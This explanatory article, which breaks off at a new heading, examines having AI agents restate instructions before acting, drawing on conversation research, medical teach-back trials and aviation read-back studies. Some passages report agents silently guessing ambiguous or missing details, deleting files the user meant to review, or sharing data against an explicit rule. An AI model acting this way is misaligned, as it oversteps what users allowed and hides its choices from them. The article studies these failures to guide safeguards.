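# Having an AI model restate an instruction before acting, as a check that it understood

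## What a restatement check is and what it is meant to catch

In a restatement check, an AI model describes in its own words what it takes the task to be before acting on a user's instruction. The user compares this restatement with their intent, which is what they want done, including any limits and purposes they left unsaid. If the two differ, the user corrects the model before it starts work. The check is meant to catch misreadings, which are differences between the user's intent and the task the model sets out to do.

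People have long used checks of this kind on one another. In teach-back, a clinician asks a patient to explain a treatment in their own words, and in a read-back, a pilot repeats a controller's clearance over the radio. The need for a similar check in software became pressing when AI language models began to work as agents, carrying out tasks through tools such as a browser, a file system or a database. If a chatbot misunderstands a question, the user gets a useless answer and asks again, but an agent that misunderstands an instruction may delete something before the user can correct it.

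Suppose a manager tells an agent with access to the company's database, "Clean up the old customer records before Friday's migration." "Old" could mean customers who have bought nothing for years, or records created long ago, some of which belong to the company's most loyal buyers. "Clean up" could mean deleting records or merging duplicates. The manager wants the agent to merge duplicates among the records from before 2015, but the agent is about to delete inactive customers. If the agent first replies, "I will permanently delete every customer with no purchase in the past three years, and finish by Thursday night," the manager can see both errors and correct them before it acts. If it replies, "I will clean up the old customer records before the migration on Friday," the manager has no way to notice either error.

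The model also has to wait for the reply. *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) describes a voice-controlled mail system that mistakes "read email messages" for "delete email messages". If the system announces the command it recognized and carries on, the user may not interrupt in time, but if it asks whether to delete the messages, the user can say no before it acts.

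### How a task can go wrong

A restatement could reveal some misreadings more easily than others, and some failures are not misreadings. Misreadings of ambiguous wording are the easiest to reveal. The model settles on one of the possible readings, and a restatement in more specific words than the user's shows which one.

Models sometimes choose one reading of an ambiguous instruction without saying so. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, describes five cases that turn on verbs with more than one practical meaning, such as "finalize". No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them. Some did no harm, but only because they happened to pick the less risky reading, which the researchers call safety by luck. Five selected cases can't show how often this happens, but they are relevant to choosing between a restatement and a clarifying question, which a model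 asks about a point it has recognised as open. A model that hasn't noticed the second meaning of "clean up" has no reason to ask which one the user meant, but it can still state what it is going to do, and a user who had the other meaning in mind can object.

Information can also be missing. For example, the manager may not have said which of two customer databases is due to migrate. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context together do not determine one intended sequence of actions. The same sentence can therefore be clear in one company and underspecified in another. "Old" is clear if the agent can read a company policy that defines it as five years without an order. Without such context, a model may guess. In the *AgentAbstain* cases on missing details, Gemini 3 Flash, an older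 Google model, chose "2020" without mentioning that it had made a choice. A restatement exposes such a guess if it includes the value that the model filled in.

Unstated limits are harder for a restatement to catch. The manager assumes that nobody would delete a customer with an unpaid invoice, and so never mentions invoices. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Gaps in the goal stopped many runs, and completion fell 57.2 percentage points below the level with full instructions. Gaps in context made agents use about 66,600 more tokens (the fragments in which models process text) without succeeding more often. When a constraint was missing, agents completed the task 0.5 points more often than with full instructions, but every completed run failed the constraint checks. Completion therefore gave the user no sign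 that the agent had broken an unstated rule, whereas a missing goal often stopped the run. A restatement could reveal this kind of misreading only if the manager noticed what it left out, or if it described the scope of the action fully enough ("all inactive customers, whatever their balance") to remind the manager of the invoices.

An instruction may also have a purpose that its literal words don't state. Deleting dead accounts and merging duplicates both help the manager if the new system charges by the record, but only merging helps if the system rejects duplicates. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tested language models on 100 planning problems in which a robot knew some of a person's goals but not all of them. The models were also given the plan the person was following. In one problem, the robot knew that a certain block belonged on top of another, but not that the person wanted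 a second pair stacked as well. None of the models asked a question unprompted. These are small artificial puzzles, very different from work on an office database, but the models' failure to ask matches the *AgentAbstain* cases. A restatement that gives a reason along with the action ("so that the new system does not import duplicates") at least shows the user the model's guess about the purpose.

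Sometimes the user made the mistake. In Brennan's example, Don types commands to copy two reports into a directory named "public". He has forgotten to create the directory, so the computer writes the first report to a file of that name and then overwrites it with the second. Both commands are legal, so the computer reports no error. A prompt asking whether to overwrite the file "public" would give Don two clues, the words "overwrite" and "file", if he reads it rather than automatically answering "yes". Similarly, a manager might type "customer" but mean "supplier". The model reads the words correctly but is about to do a task the manager does not want. This also counts as a misreading, and a faithful restatement shows it.

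A restatement cannot catch failures in carrying out the instruction. An agent may describe the merge exactly as the manager wants it and then write a faulty query, stop halfway or do something else. Brennan uses the example of a lunch invitation to separate the steps. The colleague has to receive the invitation, work out what it means, and be willing and able to come. A correct paraphrase is evidence that the colleague understood the invitation, but not that they will come.

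### Why people confirm what they have understood

The theory behind the check comes from the psychology of conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that to get something across, the speaker and listener must establish that the listener has understood it "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". They call this process grounding, because it adds to the common ground, the things that both people take each other to know. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In their example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but the question does not get across the first time. She answers "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then tells him no.

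Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, and don't rely on silence alone. People who watched only for signs of trouble would accept a good deal that they had little reason to believe. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) lists five kinds of positive evidence, roughly from weak to strong: continued attention, starting the next relevant turn, an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a demonstration of what one has understood (for instance a paraphrase), and a word-for-word repetition.

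Repetition ranks highest, but it shows only what the listener heard. A paraphrase shows how the listener understood it. Clark and Brennan find that people use both, for different purposes. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number more than 70 per cent of the time, while people who need to be sure they are talking about the same man or object tend to offer a different description. Because a typed instruction reaches the model letter for letter, the user rarely needs to check that it was received correctly, but does need a paraphrase to check how the model interpreted it.

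Most of the time people carry on without checking, and the next turn shows how they understood the last one. Clark and Schaefer quote a speaker who asks who evaluates a property and is told that the building society's surveyor does. The speaker had meant who decides the asking price, says so, and gets a new answer. That misunderstanding took a few seconds to correct. When the listener is an AI agent, the next turn may be the action itself. If a manager asks an agent to "clean up" a table and the agent empties it, the manager discovers the misunderstanding too late. A restatement lets the manager see how the agent understood the instruction before it acts.

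Such evidence takes effort to produce and understand. According to Clark and Brennan, people try to minimise the total effort that speaker and listener spend on this. A language model writes a paragraph in seconds, so nearly all the effort of a restatement falls on the user who has to read it. The restatement also needs to be accepted in turn. Clark and Schaefer explain that such exchanges eventually end because each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before. The check therefore tends to end with the user saying only "yes", which is weak evidence that they compared the restatement with what they meant.

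The word "teachback" has a separate origin in education. In the 1960s Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician, developed conversation theory, which treats learning as a form of dialogue. Its critical method, according to the summary *Conversation Theory*, was for one person to teach another what they had learned. Pask (1976), in *Styles and Strategies of Learning*, reports experiments with 62 polytechnic students, who learned such things as the classification of an imaginary animal called the Gandlemuller. Some teachback sessions required explanations that showed understanding, while others followed the same procedure but accepted correct answers alone. On a later test, depending on the group, students scored between 84 and 116 per cent of their earlier marks after the first kind of session and between 38 and 71 per cent after the second. The groups had six to nine people each, and Pask was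 measuring memory, whereas an agent about to edit a database does not need to remember the task for weeks. The result still gives a reason to doubt that going through the procedure is enough when the standard for passing is low.

### Grounding between users and agents

In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024), Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI apply grounding to AI agents. They describe twelve problems in communication between users and agents, drawing on earlier research and their own experience building such systems. They argue that stating goals and preferences is not enough if the agent misunderstands or ignores them, and that users need an easy way to verify what the agent has understood. Most of their examples are imagined, so they illustrate what can happen but not how often.

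Some are very close to the manager's case. An agent that manages server storage, archiving or deleting old data, removes project documents that the user had intended to review first. Another plans a business trip as a holiday, with scenic flights and a resort far from the meetings. A third puts sensitive data in a shared document although the user had expressly forbidden it, and Bansal and colleagues leave open whether the agent misunderstood the rule or failed to grasp its importance. A restatement check could catch a misunderstanding, because the rule might come out wrong in the restatement, but it would miss a rule that the agent understood and then neglected.

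Bansal and colleagues want agents to get permission before steps that are expensive, irreversible or likely to violate the user's preferences. They are just as worried about agents that confirm too much. In one of their examples, an agent reports every draft and schedule change on a user's social media accounts, and the user overlooks the one update that mattered among dozens, a post moved to coincide with a sensitive event. Brennan had similarly argued 25 years earlier that speech systems should ask for confirmation when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences, and repeat less back to the user when recognition has been going well.

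### Three links

For the check to stop a misreading from doing harm, the misreading has to show in the restatement, the user has to notice it, and the correction has to reach the action. Let s be the probability that a misreading shows in the restatement. Let n be the probability that the user notices a misreading that shows, and f the probability that the correction reaches the action once the user has noticed. The catch rate is the share of misreadings that the check exposes and the user's correction puts right before they do harm:

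catch rate = s × n × f

The formula is exact even if the links are not independent, because n and f are each conditional on the previous link having held. If all three probabilities are 0.8, the check catches 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, or about half of all misreadings. The check cannot catch a larger share of misreadings than its weakest link lets through. If only 30 per cent of misreadings show in the restatement, 70 per cent go uncaught even with a perfectly attentive user and a perfectly responsive model.

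The conditions matter when the numbers come from different experiments. Suppose half of all misreadings concern the verb, 90 per cent of these show in the restatement, and users notice 90 per cent of those. The other half concern unstated limits, of which 20 per cent show, and users notice 30 per cent of those. If every correction works, the catch rate is the average of 0.81 and 0.06, or about 0.44. Averaging s and n separately gives 0.55 and 0.60, and a product of only 0.33. The correct n is 0.79, because most of the misreadings that show are wrong verbs, which users are good at noticing.

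The value of f depends partly on whether the model understands the user's correction, which is itself an instruction that the model can misread. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with gaps in the instructions, labels three such failures separately: an agent may misunderstand the literal words of a user's reply, apply them to the wrong part of the task, or miss what they imply. A model could make any of these mistakes with a correction such as "No, merge them, and leave the big accounts alone."

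The formula covers only tasks that the model has misread. When the model has understood the task, the user still spends time reading the restatement and may needlessly correct the model or delay the task. If a model misreads 5 tasks in 100 and the check catches half of those, the user reads 100 restatements to stop two or three mistakes. That is worthwhile if a mistake could delete a customer database, but not if it would only leave a list badly sorted.

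## Teach-back in medicine: the procedure and the trial results

Teach-back is the closest human equivalent of a restatement check, and clinical researchers have tested it since at least 2008. It is meant to catch misunderstandings that neither side has noticed. In the interview study *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, a doctor recalls asking a patient with diabetes, who was taking glipizide, to add a second drug, metformin. Three months later the patient's blood sugar was still high. He had been taking the metformin, but he thought the doctor wanted him to stop the glipizide. He hadn't asked because nothing had seemed unclear to him.

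### The procedure

A teach-back follows an ordinary explanation. The clinician first makes clear that the explanation is being tested, not the patient. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, suggest saying "I want to make sure I explained correctly". The clinician then asks the patient to say in their own words what they have understood. If the answer has a gap or an error, the clinician explains that point again, ideally in different words, and asks again, repeating this until the patient's account is right.

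After correcting a patient, it is easy to skip asking them to restate the instruction again, but patients can misunderstand corrections too. Someone who hears "no, keep taking the glipizide" might conclude that they shouldn't take the metformin.

The opening sentence is needed because the request can sound like an exam or an insult. According to *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions*, seven studies of teach-back in emergency departments found that patients understood and remembered more but were less satisfied, and in one of them patients found it "condescending". Some hospital workers in *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice* found teach-back unnatural at first, and it made them insecure.

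For a practical skill, the clinician can ask for a show-back, in which the patient demonstrates the skill instead of describing it. This tests whether the patient can do it as well as whether they know what to do. *Teach-back*, a systematic review by Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), includes a hospital study of 42 people with asthma or chronic lung disease who learned to use an inhaler this way. After one round, 86 per cent used it correctly, and after a second round, all of them did.

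### Understanding at discharge and a few days later

Talevski and colleagues found 20 studies of teach-back, nine of them randomized trials, and 19 of the 20 reported a benefit. That record is suspiciously good, given that the reviewers searched only published work, which tends to leave out failures, and rated seven of the studies as weak. The outcomes ranged from knowledge of diabetes to happiness. In the happiness study, women with breast cancer had at least eight teaching sessions of an hour and a half or more, so the attention alone may have made them happier. Eleven of the 20 studies measured outcomes immediately after the teaching.

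Griffey and colleagues (2015) ran a randomized trial with 408 emergency patients who had limited health literacy, meaning difficulty understanding and using health information. Patients who did a teach-back understood their medicines, self-care and follow-up instructions better than those who had the standard discharge. The two groups were about equally satisfied.

*The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) reports the EM-TeBa study, which took place in the emergency department of a Dutch hospital. The first 239 patients went home as usual after a talk with the doctor. For the next 244, a nurse stayed after the doctor left and asked for a teach-back on four topics: the diagnosis, the treatment, the follow-up appointments, and the symptoms that should bring the patient back. A researcher then questioned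 every patient about whichever of these topics the doctor had covered, and phoned two to four days later to ask again. The table gives the percentage of patients whose understanding was incomplete.

| Topic | Usual discharge, at once | Teach-back, at once | Usual discharge, after 2–4 days | Teach-back, after 2–4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 18.8 | 2.5 | 19.1 | 8.3 |
| Treatment | 21.8 | 4.1 | 25.8 | 9.2 |
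| Follow-up appointments | 13.4 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| When to come back | 41.3 | 8.1 | 51.4 | 30.1 |
| At least one topic | 49.0 | 11.9 | 53.1 | 34.1 |

The teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a discharge talk of 3 minutes 11 seconds. The immediate difference of 37 percentage points is impressive for so little extra time, but it is less trustworthy than the later difference of 19 points. The researcher asked the immediate questions just after the patient had gone over the same four topics with the nurse, so a patient could do well by repeating an answer. The study was not randomized, and the researcher who scored the answers knew which group each patient belonged to.

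Most of the decline in recall was for the symptoms that should prompt patients to return for care. Many patients forgot these, but they remembered their diagnosis and treatment fairly well. The instruction to return is conditional on symptoms that may never appear, and it was also the instruction patients understood worst to begin with.

Other studies show the same fading. In one that Talevski and colleagues describe, 171 people with diabetes watched teaching videos, and those who also did a teach-back remembered more than the others right afterwards, but not two weeks later. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies, five of them randomized. In one of these, people learned to feel their own pulse for signs of an irregular heartbeat. Right after the lesson, 93 per cent could name at least one symptom. Three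 weeks later only 44.7 per cent could, though 94.7 per cent were still checking their pulse every day.

### Whether people then do the right thing

A patient who can repeat an instruction may still carry it out wrongly. The best evidence comes from parents who give medicine to children. In *Health Literacy–Informed Communication to Reduce Discharge Medication Errors in Hospitalized Children*, Carroll, Johnson and colleagues (2024) recruited 198 caregivers at an American children's hospital, each about to take home a child aged six or younger with a new liquid medicine. They randomly assigned half to the usual counselling from nurses. The other half also received an instruction sheet with pictures, went through it with a member of the study staff, and did a teach-back. The staff member then showed them how to measure the dose, and they did a show-back. Everyone went home with the same kind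 of syringe.

Two or three days later, the caregivers drew up a dose and sent a photograph of the syringe. Two people who did not know which group each caregiver was in read the amount from the photograph. Of the caregivers who had the extra session, 30.4 per cent measured an amount different from the prescribed dose, compared with 54.2 per cent of the others. Most errors were small, but two caregivers with the extra session and nine without it were off by more than a tenth. The session took about five minutes.

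About a quarter of the caregivers never sent a photograph. The group with the extra session also scored higher on health literacy at the start. When Carroll and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the gap in average error shrank from 2.3 percentage points to 1.5.

Carroll and colleagues also asked the caregivers what the dose was. In the group with the extra session, 93.4 per cent answered correctly, yet nearly a third had drawn up at least a slightly wrong amount. Some caregivers therefore stated the dose correctly but measured it wrongly, even though they had practised both a few days before.

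An earlier trial by Yin and colleagues (2008) found a larger effect. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 245 caregivers in a public hospital's emergency department to either standard counselling or a package of plain language, picture instructions, a demonstration, a measuring tool and teach-back. They counted an error only if the dose was more than 20 per cent off. With medicines for daily use, 5.4 per cent of caregivers who received the package made such an error, compared with 47.8 per cent of those who received standard counselling. With medicines to give as needed, the figures were 15.6 and 40.0 per cent.

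Hospital readmissions are a harder test, and the results are mixed. Rosa and colleagues report large falls in programmes that combined teach-back with discharge planning and follow-up. For example, 30-day readmissions after heart bypass surgery fell from 25.8 to 12.0 per cent when one such programme began. But when White and colleagues (2013) followed 276 patients with heart failure, those who had answered the teach-back questions correctly were no less likely to return to hospital. Patients with heart failure return for many reasons besides misunderstanding, so correct answers may not lead to fewer readmissions even if teach-back does find errors.

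### How much of the benefit comes from teach-back

In both medicine trials, caregivers received several forms of help at once. Carroll and colleagues encouraged caregivers to keep the instruction sheet in front of them while they measured the dose and answered the questions. Knowledge differed most on side effects, which the sheet listed. Of the caregivers with the sheet, 78.9 per cent could name at least two, compared with 18.8 per cent of those without it.

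To measure what teach-back adds, researchers have to give both groups the same instruction and ask only one group for a teach-back. Among the nine randomized trials that Şenol and colleagues review, the most direct test is a small trial by Chen and colleagues (2018), who used pictures to show 85 caregivers of young children how much fluoride toothpaste to put on the brush and also asked 43 of them for a teach-back. The caregivers applied the toothpaste immediately afterwards. The pictures brought the amounts closer to the ideal. The teach-back group came slightly closer than the pictures-only group, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.40). A trial this small could have missed a modest benefit, and the task was so simple that the pictures may have left little to correct.

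Another trial, by Zelhagh and colleagues (2026), compared three ways of teaching 60 children with type 1 diabetes and their mothers. The teach-back group ended almost 25 points ahead of the routine education group on a self-care questionnaire, but only 1.6 points ahead of a group that had multimedia lessons, and this smaller difference could again be chance. The improvement seems to have come from good teaching of either kind. Even that conclusion is tentative, because blood sugar control improved in both groups by an amount that Şenol and colleagues find hard to believe after such brief lessons.

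Şenol and colleagues grade the evidence on a standard scale from very low to high. They grade the evidence that packages including teach-back reduce dosing errors as moderate, the evidence that they improve knowledge about medicines as low, and the evidence for everything else as low or very low. None of the 14 results they examined was at low risk of bias. The grades apply to the whole packages, not to teach-back alone.

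Şenol and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomized trials in adults (Vick and colleagues, 2026), which found no consistent effect on knowledge but did find gains in self-efficacy (patients' confidence that they can manage their own care) and in how well patients kept to healthy behaviour. The certainty of the evidence was low to very low. These results are odd for a method meant to correct what people know. Teach-back may help partly by giving patients practice and attention, whether or not it uncovers an error.

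### How the check goes wrong

The most common failure is to ask a question that the patient can answer with "yes". Coleman (2026) argues in the lecture *Does that make sense?* that relying on patients' own reports of their understanding makes care less safe. Patients who have misunderstood usually don't know it. Seely and colleagues cite a study in which most patients leaving an emergency department had failed to understand at least one part of their instructions, and most of those patients were unaware of it.

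Clinicians are also poor judges of whether they are using teach-back. In a 2019 study that Seely and colleagues describe, trainee doctors believed they used it 60 per cent of the time but actually used it 2.5 per cent of the time. Actual use rose to 53 per cent after training. Perhaps the trainees had been counting "any questions?" as a teach-back.

A patient can also repeat the clinician's words without understanding them. Clinicians ask patients to use their own words to prevent this, but that isn't always enough. If the doctor had asked the man on glipizide to repeat the plan, he might well have said that he would take metformin twice a day, which was true and almost what the doctor had said. Asking "Which tablets will you take tomorrow morning?" would have exposed the error, because his answer would have differed from the one the doctor expected.

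Researchers disagree about what the check is for. Talevski and colleagues describe a cycle that continues until the patient can correctly recall the information, while Seely and colleagues describe one that ends when the patient shows adequate understanding. A patient could meet the first standard, but not the second, by repeating the words without understanding them. Seely and colleagues note that no standard definition exists, and *Definitions and use of the teach-back method in healthcare consultations with patients* (2021) recommends agreeing on one. None of the 20 studies that Talevski and colleagues reviewed assessed whether staff carried out the method as intended. Some of the weak results may therefore come from teach-backs that were done poorly, and some of the strong ones from patients who repeated information they didn't understand.

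### Finding errors and learning by retelling

Teach-back can expose a misunderstanding, which the clinician then corrects. It can also help a patient who already understood, because putting something into words makes it easier to remember, as seems to have happened with Pask's students.

Almost all the trials mix these effects, since they compare an explanation alone with an explanation followed by retelling and correction. A trial could separate them by adding a third group of patients who retell the instructions to someone who never corrects them. Any advantage of that group over the explanation alone would come from retelling, and any further advantage of the full teach-back would come from correction. A simpler option is to count the errors in each patient's first retelling. The doctors in *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs* corrected misunderstandings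 on the spot when patients were discharged, but left counting them to future work.

The inhaler study comes closest to such a count. About six of the 42 patients still made a mistake after the first round, which the demonstration revealed and a second round corrected. EM-TeBa allows a rougher estimate. If the two groups understood equally well before the nurse came in, teach-back removed the gaps of (49.0 − 11.9) / 49.0, or about 76 per cent, of the patients who would otherwise have left with one. With the results from a few days later, the same calculation gives 36 per cent. The higher figure includes the benefit of rehearsal, so the share of gaps caught and corrected was probably lower. About one patient in eight still went home with a gap, although a nurse had just checked all four topics.

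### From patients to language models

The benefits of teach-back fade over time, which weakens the case for it in medicine but matters much less for an AI agent that acts within minutes. Learning by retelling also matters less, though a model may gain something by rephrasing a task for itself. The remaining benefit is finding errors, the effect that the medical trials measured least.

The person checking an AI model's restatement may also be less able to spot a mistake than a nurse is. A nurse knows the right dose and can tell at once when a parent has it wrong. A manager who asks an agent to clean up customer records knows what result they want, but may know much less than the model about how to get it. If the agent replies that it will "merge the duplicates and cascade the deletions to linked tables", the manager will recognize the merge they wanted, but the cascading deletions may also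 remove unpaid invoices attached to the duplicate records. A manager who has never heard of cascading deletions will probably approve the plan.

Fluent rewording is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a patient. A patient who hasn't understood will often struggle to go beyond the doctor's phrases, and the doctor can hear the struggle. A language model can easily reword almost anything. For example, "I will tidy up the legacy client entries ahead of Friday's move" replaces the manager's key words with synonyms but resolves none of the ambiguities. A better check, similar to the question about tomorrow morning's tablets, is to ask the model which records will be gone on Saturday.

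Neither teach-back nor the restatement check can reveal a misunderstanding about something nobody mentioned. In EM-TeBa, doctors told only 63 per cent of patients which symptoms should bring them back. The researchers did not test the other patients on that topic, though some of those patients may have heard about it from the nurse who put on their cast. The restatement check has the same limit when the manager never mentions unpaid invoices.

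Show-back may carry over to AI agents better than teach-back does. Nearly all the parents who had the extra session could state the dose, but photographs of the syringes showed that many still drew up a slightly different one. An agent could similarly run its merge on a copy of the database and show the manager which records changed.

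## Read-backs in aviation, hospitals and the military

When an air traffic controller tells a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet, the pilot repeats the altitude over the radio in what is called the read-back. The controller compares it with the altitude they meant, which is called the hear-back. Either step can fail on its own, since the pilot can repeat the wrong altitude and the controller can miss an error. In the formula for the catch rate, the read-back corresponds to s, the probability that an error shows, and the hear-back to n, the probability that someone notices it. Few teach-back trials counted errors, but aviation researchers can count both kinds of failure because air traffic control centres record their radio traffic.

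### One clearance, from controller to pilot and back

A clearance is an instruction or permission from air traffic control. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) quotes several from recordings made at American en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. In one, a controller told an airliner to fly heading 180, join an airway and descend to 12,000 feet. The pilot replied with a heading of 120 and asked whether the altitude was 16,000 or 12,000. The controller repeated the heading and altitude. The pilot then read back a heading of 180 and reported leaving 16,000 for 12,000.

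The pilot had misheard the heading without realising it, and the read-back revealed the mistake. But the pilot knew the altitude was uncertain, and asked a clarifying question about it. The second read-back was also necessary, because it showed that the pilot had heard the correction.

In another exchange, the hear-back failed. The controller told an aircraft to descend to 17,000 feet and hold 200 knots, and gave the local air pressure as 29.97. The pilot read back the right altitude, but a speed of 300 knots and a pressure of 29.77. The controller corrected the pressure, which the pilot had said last, but missed the speed.

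### How many errors controllers catch

Cardosi's team listened to 47 hours of tape from eight en route centres. In *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996) listened to tapes of the controllers who guide aircraft into and out of busy airports. In *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) analysed ten hours of en route recordings from 2016.

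| Recordings | Hours | Instructions to pilots | Wrong read-backs | Wrong read-backs left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, eight centres (1993) | 47 | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Approach control, eight facilities (1996) | 48 | 9,409 | about 1% of read-backs | 40% |
| En route, Kansas City (2017) | 10 | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

Pilots rarely repeat an instruction wrongly. When they do, controllers catch somewhere between 60 and 90 per cent of the errors, though an earlier study of approach control by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold (1993) found that they caught only half. Controllers missed 11 per cent of the errors in a 1993 study of en route control and 40 per cent in another study of approach control. The numbers of errors are small, but chance does not easily explain the gap. Workload may explain it, since the approach controllers spoke to pilots about 273 times an hour and the en route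 controllers about 107 times.

The controllers have good conditions for noticing a mistake, because they are trained, have just spoken the instruction themselves, and usually only have to compare a few numbers. A manager who reads an AI agent's account of a task has to compare it with a purpose they may never have put into words.

Most of the errors were slips with arbitrary numbers. Radio frequencies accounted for 11 of the 27 errors in the 1993 study and eight of the nine at Kansas City. Lennertz and colleagues made their recordings because the US aviation authority was about to let Kansas City controllers send some instructions as text. They expect text to eliminate read-back and hear-back errors, although a controller can still send the wrong instruction and a pilot can still misread the right one. Instructions typed to a language model already avoid the risk of being misheard.

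Long clearances cause a disproportionate share of read-back errors. Cardosi counted the pieces of information in each clearance and found that pilots read back incorrectly 0.4 per cent of those with one piece, 0.7 per cent of those with three and 1.4 per cent of those with four. Clearances with five or more pieces made up only 4 per cent of all clearances but accounted for 26 per cent of the errors. Cardosi recommends that controllers give pilots no more than four pieces at a time when the pilots are not expecting a long message.

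Pilots also asked controllers to repeat something 51 times on the 1993 tapes and 28 times at Kansas City. In both sets of recordings, pilots who knew they were unsure cleared up more problems by asking than read-backs exposed. The models in the *AgentAbstain* cases made no such requests. Without them, a model's restatement has to expose uncertainties that a pilot would have raised unprompted.

### Why wrong read-backs get through

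Even 47 hours of tape contain too few missed errors to show why errors are missed, so researchers use the reports that pilots and controllers file voluntarily with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. People mostly report errors that had consequences, so the reports cannot show how common an error is, but they often describe in detail how it happened.

Monan (1988), in *Human Factors in Aviation Operations*, studied 417 incidents from 1981 to 1983 in which crews misheard or mishandled the numbers in a clearance. Pilots repeatedly wrote that they had read the instruction back and taken the lack of objection as confirmation. Some crews had only half heard a number, so they discussed what it probably was, read back their best guess and took the controller's silence as agreement. One crew accepted a descent to 7,000 feet and had to level off at 11,000 to clear the mountains. When they then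 asked the controller, they were told that the assigned altitude was 12,000.

These crews used the read-back as a substitute for asking, and were less careful about the instruction because they expected someone else to catch any mistake. Cardosi advises pilots not to take that chance and to ask directly about anything they doubt. A restatement check carries the same risk if a model fills a gap in the instruction with a guess and the user assumes from its confident restatement that nothing was missing.

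Controllers were often not listening to the read-backs. Many learned that they had missed a wrong one only when someone played them the tape. Official guidance allowed a busy controller to watch the aircraft on radar instead, but a misunderstanding shows up on radar only after the pilot has begun to act on it.

Until 1985, no written rule required American controllers to check read-backs. The aviation authority introduced one that February, but in June reports of missed read-back errors were still arriving at about the same rate. Monan thought it too early to judge the rule's effect. Eight years later, Cardosi thought it unrealistic to expect controllers to catch every error while doing the rest of their work.

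#### Hearing what one expects

In many of the errors, people heard what they expected to hear. Pilots who had requested a particular altitude tended to take the next instruction as permission to fly there. Monan and NASA's safety bulletin *Readback / Hearback* both describe crews who were warned of another aircraft at a certain altitude and mistook the warning for clearance to go to that altitude themselves. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) analysed 386 later reports and found pilots' expectations among the three most common contributing factors, along with similar call signs and heavy controller workload.

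A controller who has just said "200 knots" expects to hear the same number back, so they can easily miss a read-back of "300 knots". A user could likewise miss an error in a model's restatement if it repeats most of their own wording.

Expectation also makes it hard for people to notice their own mistakes. In 18 per cent of the errors in the 1998 study, the controller had said the wrong thing, or the pilot had announced a wrong intention, and the controller did not correct it. Typically, the pilot repeated the controller's mistake exactly, and the controller didn't notice. For the same reason, a manager who types "customer" but means "supplier" could miss the mistake when the model restates the instruction accurately.

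People may also skip parts of a read-back that they think are unnecessary. On the 1993 tapes, pilots answered 29 times with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and the pilot or controller corrected only 11 of these mismatches. Controllers could usually recognise the aircraft from the radar screen, the pilot's voice and the context, and none of the mismatches caused a serious problem. Cardosi found that controllers caught 24 of 27 read-back errors about what the aircraft was to do, so their attention evidently depended on what they thought mattered.

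#### Correct read-backs and wrong actions

In 71 of Monan's 417 incidents, the crew heard the instruction correctly, read it back correctly and then did something else. Most involved the altitude alerter, a device on which pilots set their assigned altitude. In one case, the first officer acknowledged an instruction containing the number 310. The captain set the alerter to 31,000 feet and had begun to descend when the first officer pointed out that 310 was a heading.

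A pilot can read back the right number without showing what it refers to. In their study of incident reports, Cardosi and colleagues therefore recommend that pilots say whether the number is an altitude or a heading. Similarly, an agent that confirms only "2015" has not told the manager whether it will keep or delete the records from before 2015.

### Tenerife

The deadliest accident in aviation history involved an ambiguous read-back. On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 was at the end of the runway at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, ready to take off, while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing along the same runway. In the fog, the crews could not see each other's aircraft, the controller could not see either one, and the airport had no ground radar.

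The KLM first officer told the tower that the aircraft was ready for take-off and waiting for its clearance. The controller replied with a route clearance, which tells a crew where to fly once they are in the air. This clearance did not give permission to take off, but it contained the words "after take-off", and the crew were expecting permission. The first officer read the route back correctly and added a few words that investigators transcribed as "we are now at take-off". By then the captain had begun to accelerate.

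The crew meant that they were taking off, but the controller understood that they were in position and waiting. He answered "OK" and, after a pause, told them to stand by for take-off. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered with each other, and the KLM crew heard little more than the "OK" and a squeal. The aircraft collided, and 583 people died.

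The first officer correctly repeated the route at length, but the information that could have prevented the collision was in the last few words, which fitted what each side already believed. The controller's "OK" was a poor hear-back because it did not show which meaning he had accepted. The crew also acted before the exchange was over, so the controller's correction would have had to reach an aircraft that was already moving.

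The speakers were Dutch and Spanish, speaking English, which may have contributed. But Cushing (1995) warns that pilots and controllers misunderstand each other even when both are fluent in English. After the accident, aviation authorities changed the standard phrases. Controllers and pilots now say "take-off" only when giving, repeating or cancelling permission to take off, and otherwise say "departure", so the two situations sound different. A restatement such as "I will clean up the old records" is ambiguous in the same way as "we are now at take-off", because it could mean either merging or deleting the records.

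### Closed-loop communication in hospitals

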